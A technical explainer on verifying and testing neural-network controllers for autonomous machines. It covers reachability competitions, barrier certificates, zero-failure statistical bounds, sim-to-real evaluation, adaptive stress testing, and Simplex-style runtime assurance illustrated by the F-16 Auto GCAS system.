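Each computed set has to be a little larger than the true set, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. For example, suppose a rover drives along a track and is s metres to one side of the centre line. Its policy commands a sideways move of −0.5s, which halves the error at every step. If the rover starts within 1 metre of the centre, it is within 0.5 metres after one step and within a millimetre after ten. An analysis using plain intervals puts the position between −1 and 1 and the move between −0.5 and 0.5, so the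 next position lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This calculation leaves out the fact that the rover moves left only when it is on the right. The set therefore grows by half at every step and extends almost 58 metres to either side after ten steps, which makes a stable controller appear unstable.

Better tools carry formulas that tie each command to the state that produced it. They may also split the starting set into small boxes and follow each one separately. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four such tools did on 12 control problems in the yearly ARCH competition. The table gives results for three of the tools on some of the problems. A time means that the tool proved the property.

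| Problem and time covered | Neurons in hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance, 5 s | 100 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Rotating body avoids an unsafe state, 3 s | 192 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaches its target height, 5 s | 192 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training, 6 s | 128 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
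| Same robot, training for robustness, 6 s | 128 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking, 40 s | 512 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

These controllers are far smaller than the networks in VNN-COMP. None of the 12 problems has a network with more than about a thousand neurons, and the proofs cover seconds of operation, often from a narrow range of starting states. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes to prove the required property. JuliaReach could prove the same property only for a starting set one-hundredth as wide in each of six directions. The tools could solve nearly the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster.

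The docking problem has gone unsolved for another year. Simulated runs look fine, but in CORA's analysis "the reachable set explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, which makes the permitted speed depend on the distance to the other spacecraft and so gives the safe set a curved boundary. JuliaReach did prove that the rule holds when the engineers halved the range of initial velocities. A team facing this result could adopt the smaller range as its operating envelope, provided something else first brings the spacecraft's velocity into that range.

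The two versions of the robot suggest another remedy, preparing for the proof during training. Standard training adjusts the network on individual states. For the robust version, the researchers used sets of nearby states, which tends to make the network's output vary less sharply. CORA then needed about 2 seconds for the proof instead of nearly 7 minutes.

### Certificates

Reachability covers a fixed length of time. A certificate can cover an unlimited one by proving that a set is invariant, so that the machine never leaves it. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

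- B(s) ≤ 0 for every allowed starting state.
- B(s) > 0 for every state in the failure set F.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(f(s, π(s), d)) ≤ 0 for every disturbance d in D.

The machine starts where B is zero or negative, and the last condition keeps it there at every step, so it can never reach F, where B is positive. For the rover, suppose the track ends 1 metre from the centre line and the wheels can slip sideways by up to δ metres at each step. With B(s) = |s| − 1, the conditions hold as long as δ is at most 0.5, because the next position from anywhere on the track is at most 0.5 + δ metres from the centre. Since the proof only has to check a single step, it covers a drive of any length and avoids the growing intervals.

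A related method uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step throughout a region where V is below some level c, the machine stays in that region and moves towards the target.

For complicated machines, nobody can write down B or V by hand, so engineers train a second network to serve as the certificate. This learned certificate may be wrong, so a solver has to check it. Engineers combine the certificate, the policy and the model of the machine into one large network, then use the solver to verify a bound on its output over the whole region of interest. If the solver finds a state that breaks a condition, engineers can add that state to the training data, retrain and check again. Similar functions can also correct commands while the machine runs.

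VNN-COMP has two sets of problems of this type. One contains 12 learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three programs settled all 12, and six of the certificates were wrong. The other set has 80 problems about a Lyapunov function for a simplified quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 and refuted 12, with less than half a minute allowed per problem on average. No other program proved any. So the technique works, but only for small systems, and few tools can apply it.

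### The model, the formula and the camera

Every closed-loop proof is about a model of the machine. In the quadrotor problem, even the physics model is a small network that the researchers trained to approximate the real equations. The proof applies to a real quadrotor only if someone bounds the model's error and includes it in the disturbance set D. For the rover, that error would use up part of the 0.5 metres available for slipping.

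Seemingly minor modeling details can reverse a verification result. In one ARCH problem, a network must swing a pendulum to within a given range of angles in half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that it does, with the network updating its command every 0.05 seconds and holding it in between, as the problem specifies. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that updates continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails.

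Assumptions about people matter as much. In a simplified collision-avoidance problem in the same competition, an aircraft descends at 22.5 feet per second towards another aircraft's path. Three tools proved that it stays clear if the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that the advice permits, but it does not stay clear if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

Models leave out some effects. A proof based on the InnoCube simulator, for example, would not have covered the delay in the satellite's reaction wheels.

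Engineers also have to write "safe" as a formula, and they can get it wrong. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. That formula was too strict, which wasted some time. A formula that is too lax is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and nobody looks further. For example, "never hit an obstacle" allows a drone to hover over a lake until its battery dies and it falls into the water.

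Camera input makes this much harder. A property such as "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake" needs a description of every image that shows a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write that as a condition on pixel values. Researchers usually prove something narrower, for example that a network's answer stays the same when a given image changes slightly. In one VNN-COMP problem set, the image changes because an indoor robot's camera moves. The best programs proved 93 of 100 cases and refuted six, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. On networks that classify traffic signs, no program proved any of the 45 cases, and the best one found counterexamples to 36.

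Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. For a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, researchers trained a generator to produce the view from any position and heading, with two extra inputs for changes in the surroundings. They connected it to the controller, which gave a combined network with only four inputs, and several programs settled all 60 verification problems about it. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce, but they do not show that the images from a real camera, for example on a wet evening, will be among them.

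### Proving the low-level controller

Many machines can benefit from these methods without a proof about pixels, because engineers can divide the software into one part that estimates the state from camera images and a small low-level controller that turns the estimate into commands. The controller then has only a handful of numbers as input, and current tools can solve problems of that kind. For example, the controller for the rotating body in the table has six inputs and 192 hidden neurons, and three tools each proved its property in 3 to 7 seconds. The same methods apply to a backup controller, whose failure would leave the machine with no other fallback.

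*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, a 2018 paper, describes how to verify a system that contains a neural network. Engineers first find regions of input in which the network's output is guaranteed to be acceptable. They then treat these guarantees as contracts and use them in place of the network to verify the whole system.

A contract for the rover could state how accurate its position estimate has to be. If the estimate is wrong by up to e metres, the policy's sideways move is wrong by up to 0.5e. The rover then stays on the track as long as

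0.5e + δ ≤ 0.5.

If the wheels can slip by 0.3 metres, the estimate must be accurate to within 0.4 metres. Tyres that slip less would allow a less accurate camera, and the engineers can calculate this trade-off before they build anything.

For machines whose main danger is misreading a scene, this approach proves only the easy part. A flawless low-level controller in the Cruise taxi would still have acted on the wrong location for the pedestrian. This limitation matters less for a satellite that measures its rotation with gyroscopes, or a tokamak controller whose basic input is the height of the plasma, although those sensors can fail too.

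Even with a camera, the contract lets the engineers ask whether the vision system's error stays below 0.4 metres throughout the operating envelope, which is a much more precise question than whether the system is safe. They usually cannot prove that the error stays below this limit, so they have to test it.

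## Testing a policy that will act only once

The rover's contract requires its vision system to locate the rover to within 0.4 metres. Suppose engineers drive the rover 300 times within its operating envelope and the error never exceeds that limit. They still can't tell whether the vision system never fails or fails once in 1,000 drives, because a system with that failure rate would stay within the limit on all 300 drives about 74% of the time. However, the result makes a failure rate of several percent very unlikely.

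### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a trial fails. If the trials are independent, n of them in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%, so

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean drives, the limit is about 1%. A limit of one in a thousand requires 2,995 clean trials, and one in a million requires about three million. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons for n above 30, to remind them that a complication they have never seen can still happen.

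The drone that carries medicine across a lake in ten minutes would need about 500 hours of flying to make 2,995 crossings. One drone flying nonstop would need 57 years to make three million.

If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs roughly 4,740 trials to show a rate of at most one in 1,000. Most teams would rather fix the fault and retrain, but that produces a different policy, so the trial count starts again. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing by luck. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If a team tests ten such policies in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

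Unlike the limit, the probability that the next run will fail depends on a prior, which states how plausible each failure rate was before the trials. If engineers treat all rates as equally likely, the probability of failure after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), or 0.33% after 300. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends building the prior from existing knowledge. For a machine with one run, that could include the record of similar machines. With few trials, the prior largely determines the result, so whoever approves the deployment should see the prior too.

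### Trials from the right conditions

The bound also holds only if the trials come from the conditions the machine will meet. Suppose the drone passes 2,995 trials in light wind, but 2% of its real crossings will be in strong gusts, where it fails half the time. Its overall failure rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the calculated limit. More trials in light wind would lower that limit without changing the real risk. Conformal calibration, a way to set alarm thresholds for monitors, relies on a similar assumption.

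Trials can be less independent than they look. A hundred flights on the same afternoon sample only one day's wind, and a wrong friction value in a simulator affects every one of a thousand simulated landings.

A machine that acts once will meet only one set of conditions, which nobody can sample in advance. Engineers therefore have to choose a range of conditions to test and argue that the real ones will fall inside it. This argument deserves as much scrutiny as the trials, because if the range is too narrow, running more trials within it won't show how the machine behaves outside it.

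### Randomising the simulator

Simulators can run as many trials as the bound requires. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes running 30,000 simulated trials of two robot arms in less than 14 hours on a single workstation. At that pace, three million trials would take about eight weeks.

Running the same simulation three million times would mostly repeat one result, so domain randomisation draws new physical properties for every run. For the drone, these might include the payload's mass, the strength of each motor, the wind and the delay between command and response. The simulator can also freeze a camera image or make the altimeter read 2 metres too high. Developers often randomise during training so that the policy learns to cope with the variation. When they do, testers need to draw fresh cases, including values beyond the training range, to find out where the policy starts to fail.

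Randomising a simulation only covers the properties that somebody thought to vary. The simulator for the InnoCube satellite, for example, left out the delay in the reaction wheels. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a comparison of robot policies in simulation and on a real arm, one policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place, which largely explains the low real success rates on the bin tasks. A wide enough range of bin masses could have exposed the problem in simulation.

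### Searching for failures

Random draws rarely produce the particular combination of events that defeats a good policy. Adaptive stress testing searches for it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train a second program by reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances, such as gusts or the movements of other vehicles, that make the machine fail. Since almost any machine fails if the disturbances are bad enough, the program looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure:

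maximise ∏ p(xₜ | sₜ), with the final state in the failure set F,

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t. The program earns log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step, so it loses reward for improbable disturbances. It earns a bonus if the run ends in failure. If not, it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which the machine escaped, and a near miss therefore scores better than an easy pass.

Lee and colleagues applied this method to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one case, a pilot took five seconds to respond to an instruction to climb. The aircraft crossed in altitude during that time, so the pilot began climbing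 from below the other aircraft.

The 18% is not an estimate of collision risk, because the search picked the disturbances and the encounters were already likely to lead to trouble. A later version had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000 across almost six million simulated encounters. The search is useful mainly because it gives engineers specific failure sequences to study and fix. If it finds no failure in an encounter, one may still exist.

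Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They found a wider variety by building knowledge about driving into the search. A search also takes a long time in a detailed simulator, because it needs many runs and each one is slow. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first find failures in a faster, less detailed simulator and then adapt them to the detailed one, which takes far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start. This suits a team that retrains its policy often and has to repeat the search each time.

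### Estimating rare failures

Searching for failures changes how often they appear in testing. In the ROBOGATE trials, one robot arm succeeded 33.3% of the time when the simulator sampled conditions broadly and 63.9% when it concentrated on the boundary between success and failure. Neither figure predicts the arm's success rate in a factory unless the sampled conditions match the factory's. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run by the probability of its conditions in real use divided by their probability in the tests.

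Suppose a strong gust hits the drone in 1 of 1,000 landings, and its altimeter drops out in 1 of 1,000, independently. Both happen together in one landing in a million. The testers instead simulate each with probability ½, so about 250 of 1,000 runs have both. Each of those runs has a weight of

(0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 0.000004.

If 100 of the 1,000 runs crash, the estimated probability of a crash from this combination is 100 × 0.000004/1,000, or 4 in 10 million, with a statistical error of about 10%. Ordinary random sampling would need roughly 280 million runs to reach the same error.

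Testers learn much less about ordinary landings from the same 1,000 runs. About 250 runs have neither problem, and each of these has a weight of almost 4. A single crash among them would raise the estimate ten-thousandfold, to about 0.4%. The testers therefore need a separate and much larger set of ordinary runs. They also need accurate values for the two input probabilities. If gusts shake the altimeter's connector so that the altimeter drops out in one gust out of ten, the true risk from the combination is a hundred times the estimate.

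Splitting is an alternative when a failure develops gradually. Suppose 1,000 simulated drones fly near a cliff and 100 of them drift to within 10 metres of it. The testers save those 100 states and start 1,000 new runs from them, with fresh random gusts. If 100 of these runs come within 5 metres, and 100 of the 1,000 runs started from there hit the cliff, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. With six such stages, 6,000 partial runs could estimate a risk of one in a million. Splitting helps little if the drone can go straight from safe flight to a crash, for instance when a rotor breaks.

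### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

All of these estimates describe the simulated machine. Engineers check how well they apply to the real one by running it repeatedly, recreating each run's starting conditions in the simulator, and comparing the outcomes.

*RESET* (2026) compared simulated and real outcomes for control programs that a language model had improved in simulation. On one robot, the outcomes agreed in 95% of 80 trials. But the real robot succeeded in 73 of the 80, so a simulator that always predicted success would have agreed in 91%, and the actual simulator may have missed four of the seven real failures. On a second robot, which succeeded in 61 of 80 trials, the outcomes agreed in 90%, compared with 76% for always predicting success, which is better evidence that the simulator can predict failures. A humanoid robot succeeded in only 33% of its real trials, compared with 84%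 in simulation on the same tasks.

The direction of the gap also varies. The policies in SO-101 Bench did 9 to 31 percentage points better in simulation. In *SimFoundry* (2026), two policies did worse in simulation on a dish-stacking task. One succeeded in every real trial but only 34% of simulated ones, and the other succeeded in 40% of real trials and no simulated ones. Both simulators were better at ranking policies than at predicting their success rates. A ranking helps a team choose which policy to deploy, but it doesn't establish whether the best one is good enough.

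Real trials are often too few to establish how often a policy fails. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) gives each task three real trials. A robot that succeeds in all three could still fail up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence.

Another approach compares two models' predictions one step at a time. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a bound, for each state and command, on the difference between a simple model and the average behaviour of a more faithful, noisy one. The bound holds with a stated probability. Engineers can add it to the disturbance set D when they prove properties of the closed loop, but if the bound is large, they may be unable to prove anything.

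### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

If a simulator is wrong in a consistent way, a few real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose a policy scores 0.80 on average across 760 simulated runs. For 60 of these, the engineers also run the real robot, which scores 0.10 less on average than its simulated counterpart. The corrected estimate is 0.70. In general,

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

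In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) construct a confidence interval for a policy's average score that is valid for any number of trials. For each candidate value of the average, a hypothetical gambler bets against it at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. The method excludes the value at 90% confidence if the gambler's money grows tenfold.

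Researchers tested how well a policy that had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a toy tomato on a plate would handle other objects. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from one photograph. Each test used 60 of these objects both in the real world and in simulation, plus up to 700 other objects in simulation only. The real robot tried each of the 60 objects from five positions, for a total of 300 attempts. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The 90% confidence interval was 0.187 wide using the real trials alone and 0.16 wide with the simulations added. Using simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for the narrower interval by over 25%.

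For a larger policy with a correlation of 0.59, it saved about 20%. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulations no longer helped. The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones, but here they came from a different collection, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones.

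Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method called control variates, which scales the correction according to how well the simulator predicts real results. With n pairs, k extra simulated runs and a correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k + n)) × Var(F),

where F is the real measurement. Even with unlimited simulation, the variance cannot fall below (1 − ρ²)Var(F)/n, so a poor simulator cannot replace real trials however often it runs.

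One study used driving data from intersections to estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle. It combined 138 real runs, each paired with a simulated counterpart, with 781 extra simulated runs. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real runs. For a walking robot, the study had 200 pairs and 400 extra simulated runs, but the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded velocity. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but with 150 pairs left for the estimate, the variance fell by only about 6%.

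Both methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues note that theirs may therefore miss safety-critical problems. Rare failures also provide little data for calibration. If none of the 60 real trials ends in a crash, a team cannot use the pairs to check whether the simulator predicts crashes correctly. The team can use these methods to measure how accurately a lander usually touches down, but not to establish a failure rate of one in a million from 60 trials without a failure.

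### A fleet's record and a single landing

The operator of a large fleet can measure its failure rate directly. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were in about 180 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries, the reduction was 95%. By the 3/n rule, a new operator whose cars had never had a serious crash would need about 14 million miles to show that its serious-crash rate was below that of human drivers.

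An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million of Waymo's miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that it was higher than the human rate in Austin. The study covered 2021 to 2024 and counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, so its figures are not directly comparable with Waymo's.

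Even this much evidence has gaps. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so earlier versions drove many of the miles. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so its very good record on city streets did not show how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane.

A planetary lander's first complete landing on the planet is the mission itself, so its team cannot measure a crash rate over many landings and compare it with a benchmark. The team can instead test the engine on a stand, fly the cameras over a desert and simulate millions of descents. The records of earlier landers also help where the hardware and conditions are similar.

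### Staged exposure

After simulation, engineers can let the policy control the real machine in stages before it attempts the full task, beginning with short, low-energy runs and phases that the machine can reverse. A delivery drone, for example, might go through four stages before its first delivery.

| Stage | What clean runs support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hover on a tether, 1 metre up | Sensors, motors and delays behave as in the simulator | Forward flight and wind higher up |
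| Fly over a field at 3 m/s | Turning, navigation and landing | Full speed |
| Fly along the shore at 10 m/s | Braking and battery use at full speed | Sensor readings over open water |
| Cross the lake without cargo | The whole task in that day's weather | Payload and other weather |

The drone has about eleven times as much kinetic energy at 10 m/s as at 3 m/s, so a mistake in the second stage does far less damage than the same mistake in the third. This difference in energy also makes success in the second stage weak evidence about braking in the third. Three hundred hovers without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for hovering, but they don't bound the rate for crossings.

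The team learns more from each stage about what to expect in the next if it predicts the results beforehand. If the simulator predicts that the drone will stop within 4 to 5 metres at 3 m/s, but the drone needs 7 metres, the team should find out why before going faster, even if nothing else went wrong. If the predictions hold as speed and distance increase, the team has some reason to trust the simulator a little beyond the tested range. A new physical effect can still make its predictions wrong, as when an altimeter that works over grass gives false readings over water.

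People can usually step in during the early stages of testing. If a pilot takes over in one run out of fifty, the team has to count that run as a failure, since nobody will be there to take over when the drone is above the lake. The team should also include runs in which the pilot deliberately lets the drone try to recover by itself, at a height and speed where a crash would be acceptable.

Waymo's return to the freeways shows that a gradual rollout can miss a specific hazard. After the pause in May, Waymo resumed freeway rides in steps from late July, but its cars still entered the Route 101 closure in November. Ordinary freeway driving is poor evidence of how a car will handle closures, so a stage meant to test this has to include closures deliberately, for example on a private track with cones and parked work vehicles.

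Starting with reversible phases leaves the most dangerous phase, for which there is often the least evidence, until last. A lander's team can use months of cruise to check its sensors and compare small engine burns with the simulator's predictions. None of this reproduces the last kilometre of the descent, where dust may block the cameras' view. For that phase, the team depends on simulations and on tests of separate parts on Earth.

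## Switching to a backup controller in time

Proofs and tests can miss a failure, and a learned policy may still give a dangerous command during its only run. So engineers add a simpler, better-understood backup controller and a monitor that switches to it while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this design, known as the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s for conventional control software. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. On a machine that nobody can override, software has to do the instructor's job.

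Runtime assurance grew out of Simplex and includes any design in which a trusted component checks an untrusted controller during operation and can replace or change its commands. When Simplex intervenes, it always replaces the command, whereas a safety filter can adjust it.

### The parts that engineers have to trust

At each step, the learned policy proposes a command and the backup controller computes its own. The monitor checks whether the machine will stay in the recoverable set R, the states from which the backup can still keep it safe. A switch then sends one of the two commands to the motors or brakes.

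Engineers have to trust the sensors, the monitor and its model of the machine, the switch, and the backup controller. They don't have to trust the policy, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works. If they replaced the policy with a random number generator, the machine would do no useful work, but it would stay in R.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that when a system can switch to a backup controller, verifying its safety becomes no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the main controller. A retrained policy still needs new performance tests.

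The argument assumes that the policy cannot interfere with the trusted parts. A neural network that shares a processor with the monitor could use up the computing time the monitor needs. Engineers can run the two on separate processors and have the switch select the backup whenever the policy or the monitor stops responding.

Hobbs and colleagues also warn against using runtime assurance as a substitute for a reasonably safe policy. Runtime assurance adds cost and more parts that can fail, and they advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job. If the backup controller can fly a delivery drone across the lake well enough, the engineers should use it alone, without the neural network.

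### The switching rule

Suppose the monitor checks the machine at regular intervals. At check k, the state is sₖ and the policy proposes the command aₖ. The rule is:

use aₖ if f(sₖ, aₖ, d) is in R for every disturbance d in D; otherwise use the backup's command, π_b(sₖ).

A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves it. If the monitor accepts the policy's command, the next state is in R, because the monitor checked this before accepting. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup takes over from a state in R and keeps the machine there. The same reasoning applies at every later check.

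The monitor has to test the next state because the policy stays in control until the next check. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 30 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 1.5 metres between checks at constant speed. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup controller at the first check where the obstacle is less than 31.5 metres away. With a limit of 30 metres, the car could pass a check at 30.1 metres and be only 28.6 metres away at the next one, which is too close to stop in time.

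If the policy accelerates at 2 m/s² during the interval, the car covers 1.51 metres and reaches 15.2 m/s. Assuming that the backup cuts the throttle at once and only the brakes are slow, the switch point becomes

1.51 + 15.2 × 0.5 + 15.2²/(2 × 5) ≈ 32.2 metres.

A monitor that receives the proposed command before the car carries it out can use 31.5 metres when the policy holds its speed and 32.2 metres when it accelerates. A monitor that receives only the car's state has to allow for the most dangerous possible command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks R by a margin based on the fastest possible change in the state and the time between checks.

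### Checking whether a state is recoverable

For a car and a stationary obstacle, a formula gives the stopping distance. For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate a conservative part of R before the run and store it, for example as a barrier certificate. The check is then very quick. However, its guarantee depends on the quality of the certificate, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a restrictive certificate makes such checks too cautious.

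The monitor can instead predict, during the run, the state that the policy's command would lead to, then simulate the backup controller taking over from there. It accepts the command only if the simulated machine avoids harm and reaches a state where it can stay safe. For example, a car could park, an aeroplane could circle, and a spacecraft could enter an orbit that stays clear of nearby objects.

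Engineers then only have to identify a small set of safe end states in advance. They can also allow for a heavier payload by changing one number in the simulation. But the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes, and a simulation that calculates the position only at separate moments can miss a collision between those moments.

One simulated path also leaves out gusts and other disturbances. The monitor can include them by running a fast version of the reachability analysis that engineers use for proofs. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* applies this to neural networks that drive cars. The system switches to a safety controller if the positions the car could reach overlap an obstacle or the positions another vehicle could reach.

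Checking a backup controller's plans during the run can remove the need to prove the controller safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe a design in which the backup can be a neural network. The backup proposes a plan for getting the machine to safety, and the monitor checks the plan before the machine relies on it. If a later plan fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. The design prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 fighters, even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

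This method suits a machine without an override because the machine always carries a plan that has already passed the check. If checking a new plan takes too long, the machine can use the stored one. Engineers still have to trust the checking program and its model.

### Handing control back

After a switch, the backup can keep control for the rest of the run or return it to the policy. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup keeps control forever in the traditional design. A switch is called latching if it stays in the backup position until a release condition holds. On the InnoCube satellite, for example, once the learned controller broke a safety limit, it stayed off until operators reset it.

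If nobody can reset the machine, a permanent latch may end the mission. The latch is still acceptable if the backup can finish the task, perhaps more slowly, or if the task matters much less than the machine. Otherwise, engineers need a release condition that the machine can check by itself.

The simplest option is to return control to the policy as soon as its command passes the check again, but this can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. Suppose a drone is inspecting a cliff and its policy keeps commanding it to fly too close. The monitor switches to the backup, which moves the drone away slightly. A tenth of a second later, the policy's command passes the check, and the policy regains control and steers toward the cliff again. This cycle could keep repeating, which would wear out the motors and make the drone jerk back and forth.

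Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means setting separate thresholds for switching to the backup and handing control back to the policy. The monitor might switch when the margin, the distance that would remain between the drone and the cliff after an emergency stop, falls below 2 metres, and hand back only when it exceeds 5. At 1 m/s, the drone then needs about six seconds for each round trip between the thresholds. However, after a switch, the policy can't work in the band between 2 and 5 metres until the drone has backed away past 5.

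The separate thresholds slow the cycle but do not end it. A policy that always heads for the cliff will keep returning to it until the battery runs low, as the unattended robot arm kept repeating its failed move. A counter can stop this, for example by making the third switch to the backup within a minute permanent.

The release condition should also require that the policy can resume control. The backup may leave the machine in a position the policy never started from in training, so engineers should test the policy from the states in which the backup typically hands over. If a sensor fault caused the switch, a wide margin is not enough to justify switching back, because the fault may still be there.

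### The system that pulls fighter jets out of dives

The best-proven Simplex switch is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it for the F-16, and it entered service in 2014. It is meant to keep pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, for example because they have passed out or lost their sense of which way is up. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

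Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path enters the buffer, the system rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. The developers chose this fixed manoeuvre, which they could verify in advance, over calculating the best escape each time. Pilots also knew it from their training, which helped them trust the system.

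In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed three times for him to recover. Hobbs and colleagues recount that Auto GCAS took over at the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The radio delay was negligible, but the student was unconscious and could not respond to any warning.

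The developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection.

To find out how late Auto GCAS should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would only just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time left than this, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the developers do not count the activation as a nuisance.

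Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, in tests that ended in 2010. If those were independent trials, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.18%. But the flights averaged about 16 pull-ups each, and pull-ups on the same flight were not independent because they shared an aircraft and a day's weather. The count is also weaker evidence about how often the system fails to act in a dive when it should.

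Auto GCAS has since saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave this count when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) gave the same totals three years earlier, so the count may not include recent cases.

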